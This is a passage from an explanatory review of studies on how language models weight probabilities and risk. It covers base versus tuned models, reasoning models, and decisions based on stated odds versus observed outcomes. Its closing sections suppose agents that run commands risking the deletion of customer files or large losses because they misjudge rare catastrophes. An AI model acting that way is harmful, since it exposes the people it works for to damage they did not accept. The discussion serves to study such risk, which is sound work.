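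Most of the published comparisons also measure something other than decision weights, such as risk aversion or similarity to people.

### The certainty effect before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models for the certainty effect, the tendency to favour a sure outcome more than expected utility theory allows. They asked pairs of questions like these:

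- Would you take an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000?
- Would you take a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000?

Under expected utility theory, the two questions are equivalent, because dividing both chances by four doesn't change which option is better. Anyone who takes the sure $3,000 should therefore also take the 25% chance of $3,000. Someone who takes the sure $3,000 but prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 must be weighting the probabilities unevenly, as in Prelec's experiment. The human weights for gains predict this switch. The 80% chance has a weight of only 61%, which makes the sure amount attractive, but the 20% and 25% chances have similar weights of 26% and 29%, so the larger prize is more attractive.

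The test therefore measures decision weights only for the step from a likely outcome to a certain one. A model could favour certainty and still give a 1% chance its proper weight.

Each model's score is the share of answers choosing the smaller prize when it is certain, minus the share choosing it when it is not. A score of 0 means no certainty effect, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After instruction tuning and RLHF |
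|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 (11B) | 0.09 | 0.17 | |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that both instruction tuning and RLHF strengthen the bias. However, the increase for T5 was not statistically significant, and OpenAI has not published everything that changed between its three models. GPT-4, a later model that OpenAI also trained with RLHF, scored 0.20 in a version of the test that included an example question, compared with 0.43 for the RLHF version of GPT-3.

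A base model can also score near zero without weighing the odds properly. If it always picks the last option, for example, the two shares are equal and the score is 0. The base GPT-3 almost always picked the last option in a related test about consumer products. Itzhak and colleagues also added examples of unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. This raised the base Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral may therefore have had the bias before tuning, and tuning may mainly have taught it how to answer this kind of question. The other base models' scores stayed low with examples.

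### Swapping the tuning data

In a follow-up experiment, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested more directly whether such biases come from pretraining or from tuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples, and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 cognitive biases.

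Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. The ordering was the same for six publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. This supports the paper's conclusion that pretraining matters more than tuning data, but even the groups with the same base overlapped heavily.

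The conclusion is also about the overall pattern of 32 biases, most of which have nothing to do with probability. The results for the certainty effect alone are much less clear:

| Base model and tuning data | Certainty effect in three training runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo with Tulu-2 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo with Flan | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 | −0.07 |
| T5 with Tulu-2 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.07 |
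| T5 with Flan | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 | 0.12 |

Four of the six OLMo runs had negative scores and four of the six T5 runs had positive ones, which Itzhak and colleagues take as further evidence for pretraining. But if each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least eight of the twelve runs would match the predicted pattern (negative for OLMo, positive for T5) about one time in five.

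With the same base model and data, changing the seed moved OLMo's score from −0.15 to 0.16. In the version of OLMo that its developers tuned and released, the score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, whereas scores increased in the 2023 paper. A researcher who trains only one model on each dataset could easily mistake variation of this size between runs for an effect of the data.

### Tuning on harmless, helpful and honest answers

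In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested whether training a model to be harmless, helpful or honest makes it more cautious about money. For each trait, they used a dataset of about 60 questions with answers that showed it, and trained on three-quarters of the questions. They tuned a Mistral model on each dataset separately and on all three together.

The researchers asked each model 180 times to describe its attitude to risk as an investor. The model with the combined training called itself risk-averse in 98% of its answers. The harmless-only model always called itself risk-neutral, and the helpful-only model nearly always did. It is uncertain how far these answers had shifted from the starting model's, because the paper describes that model as mostly risk-neutral in one place and mostly risk-loving in another.

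They also offered each model $10 and asked how much it would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing all of it.

| Model | Average investment |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | $6.98 |
| Harmless answers only | $5.00 |
| Helpful answers only | $4.98 |
| All three datasets | $1.82 |

This task can measure how cautious a model is, but not why. The model ends up with $10 on average whatever it invests, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one amount to another. Diminishing utility, loss aversion and the weight people give to an even chance would each, alone, make zero the best investment. Like other tasks with 50/50 odds, this one also can't measure how much weight a model gives to rare outcomes.

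In a more realistic task, Ouyang and colleagues told the models the average return and standard deviation of an S&P 500 fund and of ten-year Treasury notes, and asked them to divide money between the two. When these figures came from past recessions, the starting model put 43% of the money into the fund, and the model with the combined training put in 4%. Like Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions, this task stated no probabilities, so it could not show whether the models overweight small ones.

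The harmless-only model did not become especially cautious. It called itself neutral and invested exactly half of its money every time, which is evidence against explaining these results by a penalty on harm, one of the possible causes of caution discussed above. The large drop came only when the three datasets were combined. Ouyang and colleagues trained one model on each dataset, so they couldn't check how much of the difference was due to the random seed. They also started from a version of Mistral that the company OpenPipe had already optimised, which is not a base model in the sense used here.

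### More predictable choices

Wang, Li and Chen fitted utility formulas to six models, including two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The best formula predicted 70% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's choices and 94% of the tuned version's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 75% to 83%.

Tuning made the choices more regular, but it may not have changed the decision weights. A base model that often answers at random is harder to predict than a consistent one, even if both weight probabilities the same way. The lotteries used only probabilities between 20% and 80%, so they measured general attitudes to risk rather than the weighting of rare outcomes.

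The paper's abstract says that "RLHF-aligned" models fit the utility formulas poorly, but the list of models in the appendix does not describe any model that way. The two post-trained models with the worst fits are Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model (74%), and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model (60%). The only model that the list describes as trained to align with human preferences is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper groups with the instruction-tuned models. The result is therefore not evidence about RLHF, and it is weak evidence about reasoning because the researchers limited every answer to 50 tokens and prompted the DeepSeek model to reply with a single letter.

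Another part of the paper is more informative about preference optimisation. Wang, Li and Chen generated lottery choices from six known utility functions and trained all six models on them, once with SFT and once with DPO. They then tested whether each model's choices on new lotteries matched those implied by its target function. DPO came closer to the target than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and function, usually reaching 85% to 98% agreement. Preference optimisation can therefore teach a model the attitude to risk expressed in its training comparisons. However, none of the six target functions included distorted decision weights. The one based on prospect theory used only that theory's curved, loss-averse value function.

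### Similarity to human choices

If pretraining gives a model human decision weights and post-training removes them, the base model should predict people's choices better than the post-trained model. Two large studies have compared how well base and post-trained models predict human choices, and their results appear to conflict.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with a total of 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. On average, instruction-tuned models were 0.11 standard deviations worse than their base models, and reasoning models were 0.14 worse.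 The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Post-trained models usually give more predictable answers than people do, which by itself could lower their scores. Binz and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's most likely answer with people's responses. The two matched less often after post-training, whereas they would have matched at least as often as before if post-training had only made the models more certain.

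*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on 1,001 choices between two gambles, each answered by about 30 people. It measured how well the probability a model gave an option correlated with the share of people who chose it. In 90 usable pairs of models, the post-trained model had the higher correlation about 2.2 times as often as the base model did. But in repeated games such as bargaining, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

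Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people should do according to theory. This improves predictions when people roughly follow the theory, as they may in simple lotteries, and worsens them when people retaliate or bluff. It could also explain why the two studies differ, since Binz and colleagues averaged over many kinds of experiment. Binz and colleagues also used a score that penalises overconfident predictions, unlike the correlation used in the other study.

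Neither result shows whether post-training changes decision weights. In most choices between ordinary gambles, the true odds and human decision weights favour the same option, so a model can predict these choices well using either. A model could also come to behave less like people because it became less loss-averse, for example, or made fewer arithmetic mistakes.

### Reasoning and conversational models

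*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, is the only one of these studies to estimate γ at successive stages of post-training. It tests 20 models, including leading ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Six are checkpoints from Olmo 3, an open family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers also gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States.

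The experiment uses three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | A, by $33.00 to $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | A, by $4,000 to $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | B, by $0.80 to $0.70 |

Each pair has one version with the amounts as gains and another with them as losses. The researchers presented the options in both orders and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. They gave each model every version ten times. In another set of questions, they replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs from each option.

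The leading models formed two clusters. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made very similar choices, with correlations above 0.8 between any two of them. They also chose much like an expected-value maximiser, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also correlated with one another, but their correlations with expected-value choices were all below 0.5. Their answers changed much more with the order of the options and the switch from gains to losses.

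Neither group of models chose like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's. The people's own choices correlated only weakly with expected value (0.14), probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

Some open models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version, which allows a closer comparison. Ge and colleagues compared such versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In every case, the version trained for mathematical or extended reasoning fell into the reasoning cluster, so they concluded that mathematical training was the main cause of the split.

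The fitted parameters suggest that this training mostly made the models more consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sharpness of choice, k, rose from 57 to 1,000 (the maximum the researchers allowed) for gains, and from 0.01 (almost random choice) to 403 for losses. Estimates of γ changed much less, rising from 0.75 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B and falling from 0.85 to 0.81 for Qwen3-30B.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

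The Olmo 3 checkpoints come closest to showing what each stage does. Both the instruct and thinking versions go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table gives γ after each stage and, in brackets, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's choices.

| Model and stage | γ with stated odds | γ with payoff histories |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, after SFT | 0.80 (0.80) | 1.26 (0.35) |
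| 7B Instruct, after DPO | 0.81 (0.82) | 1.05 (0.37) |
| 7B Instruct, final | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.99 (0.44) |
| 7B Think, after SFT | 1.13 (1.00) | 1.04 (0.61) |
| 7B Think, after DPO | 1.16 (1.00) | 0.86 (0.96) |
| 7B Think, final | 1.16 (1.00) | 0.71 (1.00) |
| 32B Think, after SFT | 1.16 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.95) |
| 32B Think, after DPO | 1.16 (1.00) | 0.89 (0.99) |
| 32B Think, final | 1.16 (1.00) | 1.07 (0.93) |

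With stated odds, γ hardly changes after SFT. It stayed the same or rose slightly during DPO, whereas it should have fallen if DPO had taught these models to overweight rare outcomes. The instruct and thinking versions already differ after SFT, so Ge and colleagues suggest that SFT is the main source of the difference. The developers made the instruct version by applying more SFT to the thinking version's SFT checkpoint. This extra training reduced k from 1,000 to 309 for gains and from 509 to 130 for losses, making the choices less consistent.

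The estimates from payoff histories are less stable. In the 7B thinking model, overweighting appears to grow with each stage, as γ falls from 1.04 to 0.86 and then to 0.71, but the 95% intervals for the last two values overlap (0.85 to 0.99 and 0.55 to 0.97). The 32B model shows no such trend. The formula fits the instruct model's choices from payoff histories so poorly that the interval for its SFT checkpoint runs from 0.63 to 5.88. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of either DPO or reinforcement learning.

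### Why the fitted values of γ are not evidence of distortion

The formula's utility exponent (σ in the paper and α here) can offset γ. Taken alone, the γ estimates from stated odds imply that the instruct model and GPT-5.1 (γ = 0.81) overweight small probabilities and that the thinking models underweight them. But the fitted α also differs between models. It is 0.87 for GPT-5.1, so each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before, and 1.33 for the thinking models, so each additional dollar matters more.

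The certainty equivalents that these fits imply for the three pairs can be calculated with the formula from earlier, CE = x × w(p)^(1/α):

| Pair | Expected value, A and B | GPT-5.1 fit, A and B | Olmo Think fit, A and B | Choice in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33.00 and $32.64 | $29.94 and $29.50 | $40.57 and $40.01 | A |
| 2 | $4,000 and $3,500 | $3,520 and $3,500 | $4,324 and $3,500 | A |
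| 3 | $0.70 and $0.80 | $0.74 and $0.77 | $0.97 and $1.03 | B |

Both fits favour the option with the higher expected value in every pair. With losses, all the preferences reverse, as they do for someone who chooses by expected value. A model with no distortion (α = 1 and γ = 1) would therefore make the same six choices as a model with either fit. The fitted formulas also match the choices of GPT-5.1 and the Olmo thinking models almost perfectly. So the two values of γ describe the same behaviour, and neither is evidence of distorted weights.

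The paper's own checks point to the same problem. When Ge and colleagues refitted GPT-5.1's choices with the more standard version of the formula, they got α = 1.33 and γ = 1.16, the same values as for the Olmo thinking models. In the main fit, the published estimate of GPT-5.1's γ is 0.81, which falls outside its published 95% interval of 1.14 to 1.22. The researchers calculated that interval by refitting the formula to simulated choices, and those refits evidently converged on the other solution.

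Models with less consistent choices have a similar problem. The final Olmo instruct model's fitted parameters (α = 0.88, γ = 0.81) also predict choosing the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, so its γ is not evidence of distortion either. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, γ is 0.75 under the main formula, which means overweighting of small probabilities, and 3.59 under the standard formula, which means extreme underweighting. The standard formula fits better. The estimate for the human participants also changes, from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues advise treating individual parameters with caution and rely more on the general contrast between the two clusters.

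The three pairs can rule out overweighting as strong as people's, but not mild overweighting or even severe underweighting. If a model always chooses by expected value here, its γ must be at least about 0.78 whatever its α, so it can't have the human γ of 0.61. There is no comparable upper limit, since γ = 2 with α = 2 also produces all six choices. For a 1% chance, the weight would be 2.4% under the GPT-5.1 fit, 0.5% under the Olmo Think fit and 0.01% with γ = 2.

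Two more gambles would separate the GPT-5.1 and Olmo Think fits from each other and from expected value:

| | Value of a 1% chance of $100 | Value of a 99% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $1.00 | $99.00 |
| GPT-5.1 fit | $1.34 | $96.88 |
| Olmo Think fit | $1.81 | $99.57 |

A model that follows expected value would take a sure $1.20 over the 1% chance, but would take the 99% chance over a sure $98. Under the GPT-5.1 fit, a model would make the opposite choice in both cases, and under the Olmo Think fit, it would take both gambles. The 1% chance is worth more under the Olmo fit than under the GPT-5.1 fit, even though the Olmo fit underweights the 1% probability, because its utility curve makes large prizes especially attractive.

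Ge and colleagues tested no probabilities below 10%. They also tested no base model, so their results can't show whether SFT introduced a distortion, or removed or preserved one from pretraining.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) covers both base and instruction-tuned models and uses the St. Petersburg game, which has much rarer outcomes. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Every possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (a 50% chance of $2, a 25% chance of $4 and so on), so the total is infinite. When prompted to work out the expected value before naming the most they would pay to play, models still gave a finite amount in 23 of 28 responses. The median was $10 or $20, depending on the randomness setting.

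The game would be worth $10 if every prize rarer than about one in a thousand were removed. A model might offer that price because it neglected very rare outcomes, but it might also do so if it weighted them correctly and valued each additional dollar less. Human-style overweighting would raise the price, and Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with their estimates for gains, gives the game infinite value. The low prices therefore give no sign of such overweighting, but they can't show how much weight the models gave the rare prizes.

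## Stated odds compared with observed outcomes

Nearly all the experiments so far stated the odds. When people have to learn the odds from observed outcomes instead, they tend to act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. It matters for language models because a model working as an agent is seldom given probabilities but may have a record of past outcomes.

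### How experience reverses the human pattern

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents may know only this statistic. A doctor knows it too, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, so the doctor and the parents may disagree about the risk.

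In the experiment, half of 100 students read the odds of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one outcome at random from that button's gamble. They could click as long as they liked before choosing one button for a real payoff. The table shows how many students chose the gamble over a sure amount.

| Gamble and sure alternative, in points | Chose the gamble when told the odds | Chose the gamble after clicking |
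|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

The students who clicked to see outcomes showed the reverse of the fourfold pattern, avoiding unlikely gains and accepting the risk of unlikely losses. The rarest outcome in the experiment was a 2.5% chance of 32 points, and the alternative was a 25% chance of 3 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who clicked.

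Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices from description and choices from experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount and about 7.5 points when both options were risky. When one option was a sure amount, the gap grew as the risky option's outcome became rarer.

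### What a short record can show

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. An outcome with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of the outcome | Absent from 20 draws | Absent from 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Suppose many people each face a 1% chance of losing $400. They don't know the odds, so each watches 20 outcomes before deciding what to pay for insurance. About 82% see no loss and, judging only by those outcomes, pay nothing. Most of the others see exactly one loss, estimate the risk at 5%, and would pay up to $20. Their estimates average 1%, which is correct, but most people underestimate the risk because their samples are small, even though nobody has a distorted decision weight.

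A perfect reasoner may ignore a risk that has never appeared in the record if nothing else suggests that it exists. Someone who knows the loss is possible should still assign it some probability. If they start by treating every possible probability of loss as equally likely, the standard Bayesian estimate after n draws without a loss is 1/(n + 2), which is 4.5% after 20 draws and 1.0% after 100. If the true risk is 1%, a sensible person who has seen 20 draws without a loss could therefore ignore it or estimate it at more than four times its true size, depending on whether they knew the loss was possible.

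### Small samples, recency and weighting

People in these experiments relied on short records. Students in Hertwig and colleagues' study made a median of 15 clicks per problem across the two buttons. When the gamble was a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the prize. Only one of the 19 who saw it less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with four of the other six. Across the studies in which people decided how long to sample, Wulff and colleagues found a median of 20 draws. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

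Recency, the tendency to give later outcomes more weight, could add to the effect. A rare outcome seldom appears among the last few draws, so someone who relies on those draws will underweight it even after a long search. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws in half and, for each half, predicted that the student would choose the option with the better average. Predictions based on the second half were correct for 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

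However, Wulff and colleagues found recency when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, but not when the experimenter set the number of draws. This may be because people stop once recent outcomes make one option look clearly better. The last draws would then match the final choice because of when people stopped, not because they had forgotten the earlier ones.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a dispute over whether people also underweight the frequencies they observe. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested that sampling error explains the gap between choices based on stated odds and choices based on observed outcomes, since people who draw small samples usually see rare outcomes less often than the true odds imply. If so, the gap should disappear when the sample matches the odds.

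The gap between choices based on stated odds and choices based on observed outcomes persists when sampling error is small. Wulff and colleagues looked at choices where the observed frequency was within a tenth of the true probability (between 9% and 11% for a 10% chance, for example). Five of the six problems with enough such choices still showed a gap in the usual direction. In experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, the average gap was 14.8 points.

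But such a gap does not prove underweighting, because it would also appear if people overweighted rare outcomes less after experience than after a description. Studies that estimated weighting curves from experience have had mixed results. In Wulff and colleagues' review, 12 analyses found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and a few had intermediate or inconclusive results.

People may choose the option with the higher average payoff in the draws they saw, without weighting probabilities at all. Their choices matched this rule 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome and 89% when they had missed one. So people often act as if they underweight rare outcomes, but there is only weak evidence that experience gives them a different weighting curve.

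### Language models learning round by round

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave a similar test to 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each person or model copy chose between the same two options for 100 rounds without knowing the odds, and learned after each round what both options had paid. The models received past results either through the chat history or as a full list with each new question.

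Two of the four tasks included a rare outcome. In both, the alternative to the gamble was a sure payoff of zero.

| | Took a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10 | Took a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of winning 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chat history | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat history | 85% | 14% |
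| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| People | 71% | 28% |

The first gamble loses 0.1 points per round on average, and the second gains 0.1. People and models mostly took the bad gamble, and all of them except GPT-4o mini with the chat history clearly avoided the good one. Both patterns look like underweighting of the rare outcome. Sampling error alone would not produce choices this lopsided, because the expected values are so close to zero that a chooser who always picked the option with the better average so far would take each gamble about half the time.

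The models seem to have relied mainly on the latest round. On average across the four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the option that had just paid more, compared with 67% of people's. A chooser who always picked that option would take the first gamble 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, because that is how often each one beats zero. The size of the rare loss would make no difference. If a gamble had a 99% chance of winning one point and a 1% chance of losing a million, this chooser would still take it 99% of the time.

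After a rare loss, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then returned almost entirely to their earlier behaviour. In people, the effect of a rare outcome on choices was weakest three rounds after it happened and then grew for many rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the sequence. Unlike the models, people also tended to switch options after a surprise, even when the surprise favoured the option they had just chosen.

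In the condition where GPT-4o mini took the gamble 49% of the time, 92% of its choices followed the rule of repeating a choice after a positive payoff and switching after anything else. Payoffs of 0 and −1 both trigger a switch, so a chooser following this rule mostly alternates between the options and takes the gamble about 53% of the time. Because the rule alone produces a similar rate, the 49% is not evidence that GPT-4o mini weighed the rare win correctly.

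These results may not apply to current models. Horowitz and Plonsky required one-character answers, which left no room to work out an average, and both models are now several generations old. The disasters that matter most for agents are also much less likely than 10%.

A newer foraging experiment adds little evidence about rare outcomes because its losses were common. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama-3.3-70B choose among nine locations, where richer locations carried a higher risk of predator attack. The agents knew the rewards but had to learn the risks. In the last 60 of 120 rounds played alone, agents without an assigned personality chose safer locations than people did, and predators caught them in 24% of rounds, compared with 33% for people. Their fitted learning rate was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for people, suggesting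 that each outcome changed their estimates more. Even agents told to be risk-averse met a predator in about 15% of rounds. Because losses this common are often recent, an agent that overreacts to the latest outcome could look cautious here and reckless in Horowitz and Plonsky's task.

### Payoff histories in a single prompt

*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which compared reasoning and conversational models, also replaced stated odds with past payoffs, but the models only had to read them. Each question listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option and asked for one choice. The table shows the correlation between the fitted formula and the choices, and the γ estimated from the payoff histories.

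| Model | Fit with stated odds | Fit with histories | γ with histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The first three, all reasoning models, stayed close to expected value, although Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from it somewhat. Their fitted utility exponents were also between 0.98 and 1.01, so the fits show almost no distortion of payoffs or probabilities. These fits are better evidence than the estimates from stated odds, where several pairs of values described the same choices. The alternative version of the formula gives slightly different results, with γ between 0.92 and 1.24. Extrapolated to a 1% chance,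 those values imply a weight between about 0.3% and 1.4%.

The four conversational models moved away from expected value, and the formula fitted their choices poorly. Their estimates of γ are all below 1, which would mean they overweight rare outcomes, whereas people usually underweight them after experience. But under the alternative formula, γ rises to 2.10 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.51 for DeepSeek-Chat, which would mean severe underweighting, so the direction of any distortion in these two models is unknown. Their choices did become less consistent. For gains, Claude Haiku's k, which measures sharpness of choice, fell from 221 to about 5.

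Reasoning training did not always make a model good at using histories. The fit for the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 1.00 with stated odds to 0.54 with histories, while the larger Qwen3-30B-Thinking stayed at 0.94. Long prompts do not seem to be the problem, because Ge and colleagues found many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20.

The contrast with Horowitz and Plonsky's results suggests that a model that can calculate averages doesn't have to rely on the latest outcome. But the two studies used different models, gambles and instructions, so comparing them cannot show that reasoning caused the difference.

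### What an agent has to go on

An agent's decisions are more like choices based on a payoff history than choices between lotteries with stated odds. Before running a command that could delete a customer's files, an agent may have a log of earlier runs, a warning in the documentation, and what it learned about such commands in training, but these usually don't include a probability.

The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues has some of these features. Models accepted or rejected nine programming contracts, one at a time, with the results of those already accepted still in view. But failure was again about as likely as success. If the chance of failure had been 1%, nine accepted contracts would have included no failures 91% of the time.

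The reasoning models' good results with histories are reassuring only for outcomes that appear in those histories. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of causing $400 of damage, and the log contains 20 successful runs. An agent that simply averages the log will estimate the expected damage at zero and run the command to save even $1. An agent that knows the damage is possible and uses the Bayesian estimate of 4.5% will expect to lose about $18, so it won't run the command even if doing so would save $10. The true expected loss is $4, so the first agent takes too much risk and the second too little, although both weigh their own estimates correctly.

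An agent can learn from documentation about an outcome that isn't in the log. A rough human parallel is a 2011 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues, in which people received a complete list of possible outcomes after they had sampled. According to Wulff and colleagues' review, these people still overweighted rare outcomes, though less than people who read the odds. A warning could affect a model similarly, but warnings often use phrases such as "in rare cases", which each model may interpret differently. Prior knowledge could also inflate the model's estimate if training text overrepresents deleted databases as it does plane crashes.

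Researchers could give an agent logs with different numbers of successful runs, with and without a warning, and ask it to estimate the risk before it chooses. Comparing the estimate with the choice would show whether the agent misjudged the risk or gave it a distorted decision weight.

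## What the weights mean for agents that risk a rare catastrophe

Suppose an agent does know the odds. It is about to run a database command with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a check that removes the risk costs $2,000. The expected loss without the check is 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, so an agent that goes by expected value skips the check.

If the agent values dollars linearly, it buys the check whenever it gives the 0.1% chance a weight above 0.2%. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, this happens once γ falls below about 0.90, so a mild distortion is enough to change the decision. The agent buys the check with their γ of 0.61 for gains, which makes the risk count as a loss of about $14,500. It also buys the check with the γ of 0.81 that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* estimates for GPT-5.1, which makes the risk count as a loss of about $3,700.

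The same curves also make the agent gamble. Suppose it can spend $2,000 on a search that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the company $1 million. The expected gain is $1,000, but the agent values the search at $14,500 or $3,700, depending on the curve, so it pays for it. An agent that was only averse to large losses would buy the check but decline the search. Over 1,000 decisions of each kind, the agent that buys both would spend $4 million and get back $2 million on average, half in avoided losses and half in savings.

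The $3,700 figure is extrapolated from probabilities of 10% and above. It also leaves out the utility exponent (α) of 0.87 from the same fit. The last column below includes the exponent from each fit.

| Weights | Weight on a 0.1% chance | Most the agent would pay for the check, dollars at face value | Most it would pay with the fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 0.10% | $1,000 | |
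| Human, from gains (γ = 0.61, α = 0.88) | 1.45% | $14,500 | $8,100 |
| Human, from losses (γ = 0.69, α = 0.88) | 0.84% | $8,400 | $4,400 |
| GPT-5.1 fit (γ = 0.81, α = 0.87) | 0.37% | $3,700 | $1,600 |
| Olmo Think fit (γ = 1.16, α = 1.33) | 0.03% | $330 | $2,400 |

Including the exponents reverses the decision that each model's fit implies. The GPT-5.1 fit now implies skipping the $2,000 check even though it overweights the risk, and the Olmo Think fit implies buying it even though it underweights the risk. Since both fits describe the same choices, they can't predict what either model would do here.

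### Splitting and repeating a hazard

A distorted weighting curve makes an agent's caution depend on how it divides up its work. Suppose a job consists of ten commands, each with its own 0.1% chance of a $1 million loss. The chance that at least one goes wrong is just under 1%, and the expected loss for the whole job is $10,000. An agent with a γ of 0.61 that considers each command separately would pay up to $14,500 per command for a check that prevents the loss, or $145,000 in total. If it treats the job as a single action with a 1% risk, it would pay up to $55,000. With a γ of 0.81, the totals are $37,000 for separate commands and $23,500 for a single action.

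Splitting has the opposite effect on an agent that ignores small risks. If it treats anything below 0.5% as zero, it will run all ten commands unchecked, although it would have checked a single script with a 1% risk. Nobody has established whether language models neglect such small chances or overweight them. One way to avoid the problem is to limit the total risk of the job. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on single steps miss risk that builds up across them, and it gives all the steps one shared risk budget.

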